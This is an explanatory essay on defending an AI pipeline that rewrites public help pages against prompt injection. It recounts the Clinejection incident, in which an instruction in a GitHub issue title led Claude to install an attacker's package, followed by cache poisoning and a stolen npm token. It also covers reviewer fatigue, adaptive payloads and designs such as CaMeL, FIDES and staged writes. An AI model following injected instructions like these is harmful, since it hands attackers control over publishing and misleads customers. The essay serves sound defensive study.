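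An attacker who could run code in the issue job could get around this limit through a build cache, where GitHub's automated jobs keep downloaded components so that they don't have to fetch them each time. The issue job shared a cache with the job that built and published a test version of Cline every night. It couldn't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub had recently started discarding old ones as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB. The attacker could therefore fill the cache to force out the legitimate components, then leave altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials, which also worked for regular releases.

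Khan demonstrated the first step on a copy of the repository. He put an instruction in an issue title for Claude to install a package that could run code of the attacker's choice. Claude complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He did not test the attack on Cline's own repository, as he stressed in an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. His account of the later steps is based on Cline's public configuration and on a cache technique he had used successfully in other investigations.

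Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without a substantive reply. On 9 February, he published his findings. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers install software packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced them all.

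At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The attacker left the program itself unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public security advisory, rates the incident's severity as "low". The incident did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

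It is less certain that this attacker used prompt injection. Khan noticed that failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February matched the traces of his own public cache tool. He concluded that someone had probably tampered with the cache, and thought the issue job was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the later attack exploited the same flaw. The AI Incident Database says only that this "reportedly" happened, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Khan's test shows that the injection worked on a copy, and the February package shows that someone had a valid token, but no public record connects the two.

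The issue job could have passed the Rule of Two if judged by its listed permissions. It processed strangers' text and could act on it, but it seemed to have almost no sensitive access beyond the key to its own Anthropic account. But it could reach the publishing system through the shared cache. Rizwan now compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to a shell, the same standard David C proposed for judging tools.

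Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could publish straight to npm without that approval.

For the help desk, this means finding out which other systems use the help pages. The company might have a chatbot that answers customers from them, or a job that translates them into other languages. A false number on the billing page would then spread to the chatbot's answers or the translations, although neither system appears in the pipeline's list of tools.

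### Where the two rules fall short

If the operator of the notice page removes all private data from the transcripts before the model processes them, the trifecta is incomplete and the pipeline appears to have only properties A and C. But a caller can still use the pipeline to deface the page or publish a false phone number.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) argued that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can cause harm without any private data. He therefore objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He welcomed Meta's rule itself because it included changes of state, which his own trifecta left out.

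Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B may write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter for its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's answer resolves the objection only if the operator recognises which systems are sensitive. A live help page should count as one, because customers call the numbers on it and follow its payment instructions, and whoever controls those can take their money. An operator who thinks of sensitivity as confidentiality would leave the page out, since it is public and contains no secrets. If the page does count, the pipeline still has all three properties after the private data is removed, and it needs supervision.

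Meta also limits the rule to the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it doesn't cover lower-consequence outcomes such as misinformation in an agent's response. It is reasonable to classify misinformation this way when an assistant answers one person, who can question the answer. But at the help desk, the response becomes a public page, where the same false sentence can mislead every customer who looks up how to pay.

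Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a warning without reading it. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and admits that the rule is hard to apply to background processes when human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A pipeline that handles 500 transcripts a day is such a process. If its operator doesn't want an editor to approve every change, the only alternative Meta gives is "another reliable means of validation", and it doesn't specify what would qualify. One candidate is a staged write, in which the model can only request a change and separate code either carries it out or rejects it.

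## What the human reviewer did, and what changes without one

Under the Rule of Two, a pipeline like version 2 of the help desk needs supervision. In version 1, an editor provides it by reading every draft. An operator who wants to remove the editor should first write down what the editor does, since "approves drafts" leaves out most of the job.

### Four functions of the editor

The reviewer's obvious function is to stop bad output. The editor discards a draft that contains a false phone number or a customer's address, whether the cause was an attacker, a misheard word or the model's own mistake.

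An editor can also notice an attack and report it. Someone who finds an unfamiliar phone number in a draft can open the transcript, find the sentence it came from, ask for the caller to be blocked and search other calls for the same words. Discarding the draft protects one page, but reporting the attack also protects against the caller's later attempts. To recognize an attack, the editor needs the transcript and must know what a payload looks like. An editor who mistakes the number for a typing error will correct it without reporting it.

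The editor also slows publication, though this is not a formal duty. If a draft waits until the afternoon, a colleague has several hours to report a problem. One person can approve only a limited number of drafts. At 500 in an eight-hour day, the editor has just under a minute for each.

Finally, the editor takes responsibility. If a help page turns out to be wrong, the company knows who approved it and can ask why. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. At the help desk, that would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on how fast the pages change.

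An operator can replace the reviewer's functions separately. A few lines of code can hold every edit for four hours or limit edits per day, which restores some of the slowness of human review. A program cannot be held responsible for a page, so a company that removes the editor still has to name a person who is.

### What an attacker gains

In version 1, a payload has to work on the model and then get past the editor. The editor catches any payload with a conspicuous effect, such as one that makes the model insult customers, praise a competitor or rewrite a page unrelated to the call. Without the editor, these payloads succeed whenever the model complies, so the attacker has more usable payloads even though the model is no easier to hijack.

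Without the editor, the attacker also learns more from each attempt. In version 1, a caller whose number never appears on the billing page can't tell whether the model ignored the sentence or the editor removed it. In version 2, the caller can see the result on the page and call back with different wording.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe a product that gave attackers this kind of help. In 2025, their team at IBM Research ran penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses, on two proprietary agent systems. One was an assistant that analysed bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. It was open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine a payload in their own repository before attacking a more valuable one.

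A single flaw can do more harm when the pipeline works quickly. Suppose a newsletter contains a payload, and customers forward it to the help desk with questions about their invoices. An editor who saw the same odd sentence in three drafts in one morning would probably stop and ask about it. Version 2 would process every copy, and could put the false number back on the billing page after an employee had corrected it.

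### The arithmetic for the help desk

Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 is hostile, that 2% of payloads hijack the model, and that the editor catches 80% of hijacks. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the quantities combine. At 500 transcripts a day, the help desk processes 182,500 a year, and the expected number of hijacks is

182,500 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 3.65.

The editor reduces the number that reach the website from about 3.7 a year, which is all of them, to about 0.7, or one in five.

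These averages describe strangers who each try once, but a single attacker might try 50 times. If each try has the same chance p of putting a hijack on the website, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^50. That chance is about 64% without the editor, when p is 0.02, and about 18% with the editor, when p falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004.

If the editor raises the alarm at the first catch and the company then blocks the attacker, a hijacked output gets published only if the editor misses the first one. There is a 64% chance of at least one hijack within 50 tries and a 20% chance that the editor misses the first, so the attacker's overall chance of success is about 13%.

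The alarm seems to add little here, but it becomes more useful as the attacker makes more tries. Over 500 tries, an editor who only discards drafts would have about an 87% chance of letting at least one hijack through. If the first catch ends the attack, that chance never rises above 20%, however many tries the attacker had planned. Blocking an attacker is harder in practice because a caller can come back with another phone number.

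The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a real attacker's wouldn't be. An adaptive attacker keeps the wording that nearly worked and drops the rest, so the chance of success rises with each try. An average of 2% could also mean that one payload in 50 works almost every time, and whoever finds it can reuse it or share it. For both reasons, 64% is too low for an attacker who can see the results. The editor's mistakes aren't independent either, since a draft plausible enough to pass review once would probably pass again.

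### How much an editor catches

The assumed catch rate of 80% may be far too high. People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

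A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. Under the assumptions above, only one help-desk draft in 50,000 would contain a hijack, so even a perfect editor would rarely reject a draft for that reason.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The help desk's editor would review more than 50 drafts within the first hour of the day.

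These numbers may not apply directly to an editor. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and the prompts interrupted another task, whereas an editor's whole job is to read drafts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for an automated classifier to take over most approvals, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People also respond differently to different kinds of approval requests. When Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time, though they may often have disliked the plan without finding anything wrong in it.

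The table repeats the calculation with the measured rate alongside the assumed one.

| Editor | Published hijacks a year | Chance of at least one in 50 tries | Same chance if the first catch ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 64% | No catches, so still 64% |
| Catches 80% | 0.7 | 18% | 13% |
| Catches 13.6% | 3.2 | 58% | 55% |

At the lower rate, the editor adds very little protection while the company goes on paying for it, and probably relying on it.

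Some hijacks are much easier to spot than others, though, so no single detection rate can describe an editor. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem.

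Proofreading won't reveal a false phone number, because it has the right number of digits and sits in the right place on the page. An editor will catch it by looking the number up in the company's directory. The help desk has most reason to fear this attack, and how often an editor catches it depends on whether they check the directory every time.

Good results also make people check less. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. This can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it.

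An operator can measure how far this has gone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in the output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The help desk could add one fake hijacked draft to the queue each week, with code to block its publication if the editor approves it. After a year, the company would have about 50 results to estimate its own catch rate from. The editor would also see a hijacked draft every week, instead of about once every 100 days.

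### Reviewing the text and reviewing the action

An editor who reads a draft reviews text. When a model has a write tool, someone also has to review the action: which page will change, what will be removed from it, and what the new version will contain. A well-written paragraph about invoices can look fine by itself even when the tool is about to replace the company's refund policy with it.

In the IBM tests, the team that built the GitHub assistant relied on an even weaker form of approval. A developer started the assistant by tagging a bug report, and the team told Eykholt and colleagues that anyone who did so was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub bug reports, like emails and web pages, can contain hidden text, so a developer could read all the visible text, find nothing wrong and still trigger a payload.

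Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary". Their evidence shows that review can fail but does not measure how often. It is also stronger evidence against approving inputs than against approving outputs, because the developer consented before the assistant had done anything, while the help desk's editor sees the finished draft. The help desk's closest equivalent to the developer's consent would be an employee reading a transcript and clicking a button to let the pipeline act on it.

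Reading an agent's own account of its work is no substitute for reviewing the work itself. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) found that a hijacked agent's final reply may show the user nothing unusual.

Human approval can fail when users turn it off or can't see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. A few reports involved both problems.

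The help desk could easily make the second mistake. If the approval screen shows the page's identifier and 600 words of replacement text, the editor would have to remember the old page to notice a new phone number. A comparison that marks every changed word would make the number easy to see. Ordinary code should produce this comparison from the actual tool call, because a summary written by the model could leave out the change that matters. The code should then publish exactly the version that the editor approved.

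### How oversight erodes

Companies often drop or weaken a review because it never seems to find anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger explains this in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay that Willison (2025) discussed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation relaxes its safety rules, suffers no harm and comes to treat the relaxed rules as normal. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example. Willison had also been worrying that people may not take prompt injection seriously without a high-profile case of serious economic harm.

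Suppose the company tries version 2 for 30 days before deciding whether to keep it. At the help desk's rate of 3.65 hijacks a year, the expected number in that month is 0.3, and the chance of none is about 74%. The trial would probably go well, but the company would have learned almost nothing about the risk. Even if a hijack did occur, people might not notice it before the trial ended.

The editor's record would be just as uninformative. An editor who catches 80% of hijacks would still catch nothing in about 79% of months, and after a quarter with no catches a manager could reasonably question whether the editor is worth the salary. Rehberger's argument doesn't establish that every review that catches nothing is worth keeping. Some are useless, and an attacker may never turn up. But a short period without incidents is not enough to distinguish a useful review from a useless one, which is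 another reason to plant errors and count how many the editor catches.

### Review under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, removing the editor can also create a legal duty. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they are exempt only if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

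Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A grace period until December covers only a separate duty on providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form. Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the August date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

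Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines from July (2026), someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. An editor who approves a draft every minute would probably fall short, and so would a second model that checks the first. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer covers the result. A company that reviews its help pages once and then lets version 2 rewrite them can't rely on the original review.

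Many help-desk pages probably fall outside the article. The guidelines exclude product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or consumer safety, and instructions for finding an invoice seem at least as remote from public debate. A page about a charger that overheats is more likely to be covered, because consumer safety is on the Commission's list of public-interest topics. The article very likely covers a pipeline that publishes summaries of town council meetings from their transcripts.

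The article lets a publisher release text that no human has read if the publisher discloses the use of AI. The disclosure gives readers a reason for caution, but a customer who sees the label on the billing page still cannot tell that the phone number is false.

### Which outputs should keep a reviewer

A person should review the output before release whenever an outsider could have written any part of the input and either the company can't undo the output's effect or the people who rely on the output can't check it themselves. The input includes any page the pipeline has previously rewritten without review.

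Restoring the original text doesn't undo the effects of the altered version. The company can put the old billing page back in seconds, but it can't recover money a customer has paid to a fraudster or make strangers forget a private address.

The audience matters because some readers can spot an error themselves. An employee who took a call can recognise a bad summary of it, but a member of the public can't. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, describes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude Code run without approval prompts for all his own coding. But when it reviews colleagues' code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. This is one person's habit, described in a vendor's publicity, but it is sensible to treat reviews sent to colleagues differently from his own coding.

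Applied to the help desk, the rule gives these results:

| Output | Could an outsider have written the input? | Can the company undo the effect? | Can the people who rely on it check it? | Review before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, payment instruction or link on a help page | Yes | Not once a customer has paid or clicked | No | Yes |
| Public notice about a caller's problem | Yes | Not if it reveals private details | No | Yes |
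| New name for a menu on a help page | Yes | Yes | Yes, customers can see the menu in the product | No, if nothing else changes |
| Call summary for the employee who took the call | Yes | Yes, if the employee corrects it before acting on it | Yes | No |
| Chart of call lengths | No, the phone system supplies the data | Yes | Yes, against the phone system's records | No |

The operator has to apply the rule to what an edit changes, regardless of what the call was about. Some errors in the unreviewed rows will be published, and the company can look for them by reading a sample afterward.

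Reviewing fewer outputs may also make the remaining reviews better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled an agent whose risky actions go to a reviewer who tires with each request. Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions made the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not observations of real reviewers, but it agrees with the decline Anthropic measured over a session. If the rule sent the editor 40 of the help desk's 500 daily drafts, the editor could spend 12 minutes on each instead of one, long enough to look up a phone number in the company's directory.

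## Separating the model that reads from the power to write

If the editor reads 40 of each day's 500 drafts, the help desk publishes the other 460 unread. On the earlier assumptions, a few of the unread drafts each year will come from a hijacked model, so the operator needs a design in which a hijacked model can do little. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the guiding principle that once a model has taken in untrusted input, the system around it must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

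"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. It recommends building each agent for a single application, with limits suited to that application. Such limits are easier to set for a pipeline that does the same job 500 times a day than for an assistant that has to handle any request.

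### A reader without tools

In the simplest design, the model has no tools and writes no free text. It fills in a short form, and ordinary code controls how the answers are used. Suppose the help desk wants a page to show which menu contains the reset button. The model records where the caller found the button by choosing one of the product's 12 menus or "not mentioned". The code rejects any other answer and inserts a valid menu name into a sentence that an employee wrote in advance.

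A payload can still make the model choose the wrong menu, but it can't add a phone number, because no field accepts one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar assistant that collects invoices. A separate model call checks each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can still be counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same by supplying a real one.

Separate answers also let the code combine evidence from many calls. The help desk could have the model check each transcript for a report of a missing reset button, and have the code publish a standard notice once 20 different customers have reported it in a day. One hijacked answer then counts as only one of the 20 reports needed. Someone with 20 customer accounts could still trigger the notice, but 20 lying callers could also mislead a company that uses no language model.

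The disadvantage is that the pages can contain only what someone foresaw. If a caller describes a new fault, the form has no place for it. How much this matters depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a medical chatbot to remain useful if it records symptoms in a rigid format, but a coding assistant that sees only formal descriptions of other people's software loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

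### A plan made before the model reads the transcript

For tasks that need free text or several tools, a system can use a plan-then-execute design, fixing the list of tool calls before it processes any untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A payload in a calendar entry can't add a tool call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both.

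An office assistant needs a model to make the plan because each request is new, but the help desk's task never changes, so a developer can write its plan once as ordinary code. The code reads the transcript, fetches the page for that ticket, has the model write new text, and saves the text to the same page. Someone who calls about the reset button then can't get the billing page changed.

The payload in the calendar can still change the body of the email, because the plan leaves the body blank and the text that fills it comes from the calendar. The help desk has the same gap. Its plan fixes the call to update_article and the page to be updated, but the model supplies the new text after reading the transcript. If the ticket concerns billing, the caller's false phone number reaches the billing page through a tool call that the plan fully authorised. Protecting the plan prevents what Wen and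 colleagues call control-flow manipulation, but not manipulation of the data that flows through the plan.

Fixed tools can also leave too much freedom in their other arguments. An assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command could still find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes attacks that use false information to send the run down a branch the attacker prefers, where every step still belongs to the original plan. Such agents need many branches, and roughly half of the steps in their plans were fallbacks that did not run on a given occasion. The help desk's plan may have only one branch, which edits the page if the call shows that it is out of date, but a caller can trigger that edit with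 a single false claim.

A fixed plan also makes the pipeline less flexible. If a call reveals mistakes on two pages, the pipeline will correct only the page in its plan.

### The dual-model pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models so that the one making plans never sees untrusted content. This privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted content. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes results between them under placeholder names.

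Suppose a user wants to write to a customer whose address appears in a long email from that customer. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the orchestrator stores it as $VAR. The privileged model outputs a function call that sends an email to $VAR, and the orchestrator substitutes the real address only when it runs the function. The privileged model never receives text from the customer's email, so instructions injected there can't reach it.

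But the payload can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the customer's, and the privileged model can't detect the substitution because it never reads the address. If the quarantined model also drafts the message, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the draft could contain hidden private data or a new payload aimed at the recipient's assistant.

The privileged model also has to plan without seeing the material, which makes some requests difficult. An assistant told to "do the tasks in this email" can't plan the work until it knows what the tasks are. The help desk avoids this problem because the developer's code already does what the privileged model would do. Its model only needs to read a transcript and return text, so the operator can remove its access to update_article without making the drafts worse.

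### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds a check on the values that pass between the two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced it, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy written as an ordinary Python function examines the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

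Suppose the billing page stores its phone number in a separate field. The operator could write a policy that accepts a number for this field only if it came from the company's directory. The interpreter would then reject a number that the quarantined model took from a transcript, without anyone having to decide whether the caller's words look like an attack.

This protection weakens if the number is inside a paragraph, because CaMeL then records sources for the paragraph as a whole, and those include the transcript. Every correct paragraph the pipeline writes also has the transcript among its sources, so a policy based on origin must either allow all of these paragraphs or refuse them all. To get more protection from CaMeL, an operator has to create separate values for the sensitive parts of a page, such as phone numbers, links and payment details.

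CaMeL also takes some work to set up. The privileged model writes a program to handle each tool's output before seeing that output, so a developer has to document its format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems with several agents, found this necessary for reasonable performance but describes it as a modest, one-time job. For a help desk with one tool, it would take very little time.

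Because CaMeL applies its policies only when a tool is about to run, an agent may do a lot of work before a refusal. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, which checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps the program could take and the order in which it could take them. A program called a model checker then tests every route against rules such as

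A[¬call_isolate_host U call_confirm_host].

This rule comes from a security team's workflow. A means "on every route" and U means "until", so the agent may not disconnect a computer from the network until it has confirmed the computer's identity. The help desk could similarly require the code to save a copy of a page before changing it. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports the route that breaks it to the privileged model, which can try to repair the plan. The check treats a loop as able to stop or continue after any round, so it may reject some safe plans.

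### Information-flow labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses labels that follow data through every step of a run. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted. When the system combines two pieces, the result takes the less trusted label:

T ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ stands for combining labels. A help page that an employee wrote has the label T, but a draft based on that page and a caller's transcript has the label U.

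A second label lists the people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, FIDES compares these labels with a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if every part of the request is trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. To stop one untrusted email from blocking the rest of a task, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, and the planning model works with the variables' names.

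When the planning model needs information about a variable's contents, FIDES can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list. It includes the type of answer in the label, because a short answer can carry little of an attacker's influence. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and the 13 possible answers on the menu form carry less than four. Neither can convey an arbitrary ten-digit phone number, which needs about 33 bits. But a single bit can still do damage if it determines something important, such as whether to take down a page.

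The operator must choose between two unsatisfactory policies for the help desk's free text. If the policy requires the text of an edit to be trusted, FIDES will block every draft, because every draft depends on a transcript. If it requires only the choice of page to be trusted, FIDES will let the false phone number through. Costa and colleagues recognise this trade-off, noting that an email can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary and that a stricter policy on arguments would prevent this.

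The reader labels produce a similar result. A transcript contains private details, so only the customer and certain employees may read it, and the same restriction applies to any text based on it. FIDES would block that text from a public page, which prevents leaks but also prevents publication. The operator could remove private details before the transcript reaches the model, or publish only answers from a fixed list. Even then, the labels don't cover what an observer can infer from which tools ran, for example by noticing that a particular page changed after a call.

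### What the AgentDojo results measure

Researchers often compare these designs on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. The tests measure how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An agent without defences allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

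| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so better models will probably recover some of the lost tasks.

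The absence of successful attacks is less reassuring for a help desk. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and excluded some, including those that changed the agent's text without affecting its tool calls or leaking private data. That exclusion is reasonable for a study of tool use, but it would also cover an attack that put a false number in an authorised edit to the billing page.

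Separation can leave an agent just as useful. In AGENTSYS, by Wen and colleagues, isolated workers handle the output of tools, and ordinary code checks the format of what they return to the main agent. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and additional checks reduced it to 0.78%. When there were no attacks, the full system completed 64.36% of user tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent.

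AgentDojo uses payloads with fixed wording, which makes some defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the payloads repeatedly, telling it only how often each one succeeded. A caller who checks a help page after every attempt learns about as much. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had stopped nearly all of the fixed payloads. The rewritten payloads got past all of these defences except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make.

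Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content required instead of naming an action. Version 2 of the help desk gives its model some of that freedom by asking it to correct anything a call shows to be out of date. Limiting the model to a fixed page and a fixed kind of edit removes that freedom without changing the model itself.

### GitHub's staged writes

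GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers run AI agents inside GitHub's automation service, for jobs such as answering bug reports or correcting documentation. Strangers write many of the bug reports, and the agent's replies may be public, so the service faces much the same problem as the help desk. GitHub's solution is a complete example of staged writes.

When a stranger files a bug report that contains a payload, code filters the report before the agent receives it. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the code disables HTML tags, removes control characters, and replaces links to unapproved sites with the word "redacted". An ordinary English sentence passes through unchanged, so the rest of the design has to assume that the payload reaches the agent.

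The agent can read the repository but can't change it. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, behind a firewall that limits which sites it can contact. GitHub keeps the passwords for the language model and other services in separate containers. A payload can make the agent search its files for passwords, but GitHub designed the system so that those files contain none.

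To post a comment, the agent calls a function that only adds the request to a file. After the agent finishes, a separate job sends the saved requests to another model, with instructions to look for leaked passwords, malicious code and policy breaches. This model can't write to the repository, but it can stop the workflow before anything is published. It reads text that a hijacked agent may have written, so a payload could target it too, and the operator shouldn't rely on it alone.

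Ordinary code then checks the requests in the order set by GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026). It first checks the format of each request, then compares the number of requests with a cap, then cleans the text and removes unapproved links. If a request concerns another repository, the code also checks that the operator has allowed it. Only requests that pass every stage reach GitHub's live systems.

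The operator chooses which types of operation an agent may request. By default, most types also have a cap per run, such as one new issue or one comment, according to GitHub's user documentation, *Safe Outputs*. The job that carries out a request has only the permissions for that operation, so a job that creates issues can't alter code.

The specification also restricts who chooses the destination. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the run, and the issue's number comes from GitHub's record of the event. The operator can name another fixed destination. The agent can choose the destination only if the operator enters an asterisk, which stands for any destination.

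These limits don't ensure that the comment is true or appropriate. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but unsuitable content, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

GitHub states in its documentation that outputs may publish content or merge code automatically, and that whether review is required depends on the configuration. InfoQ's news report on the system, *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems*, instead described all changes as "subject to approval before being applied". The documentation is the better guide. A proposed code change normally waits for someone to merge it, which may explain InfoQ's description, but a comment is visible as soon as the job posts it. An operator who copied this design believing it included human approval could accidentally create an unreviewed output channel.

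### Rebuilding update_article

The original tool, update_article(id, body), lets the model choose any help page and replace all its text. In the redesign, the model can only request update_article(body), where the body is a single paragraph. Separate code chooses the page, applies the rules below and makes the change with its own login, which the model can't use.

| Rule | What it prevents | What a hijack can still do |
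|---|---|---|
| Code chooses the page from the category that an employee gave the ticket | A call about the reset button changes the billing page | Put false text on the page for that category |
| Code accepts one change per transcript | One payload rewrites many pages | Make one change for each call |
| The model can add or replace one paragraph, and code keeps all the others | A hijack wipes a page or removes its warnings | Replace a useful paragraph with a misleading one |
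| Code saves the old version where the pipeline's login can't alter it | The company permanently loses the original text | Mislead readers until someone restores the page |
| The login works only for the how-to section of the website | A coding mistake exposes the billing or refund pages | Put a false billing number on a how-to page |

The first rule works only if someone at the company assigns the category. If callers choose it through a telephone menu or web form, they also choose which page the code changes. The code must not take the category from the subject line either, because whoever opened the ticket wrote that line. If nobody at the company has assigned a category, as may happen with a voicemail, the code should make no change.

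A limit of one change per transcript still allows 500 changes a day, and it doesn't stop someone who calls 50 times. GitHub's caps also apply only to a single run. The help desk therefore needs an additional limit across all runs, such as two automatic changes per page per day. This may hold back some useful corrections to a busy page, but the code can put them in the editor's queue.

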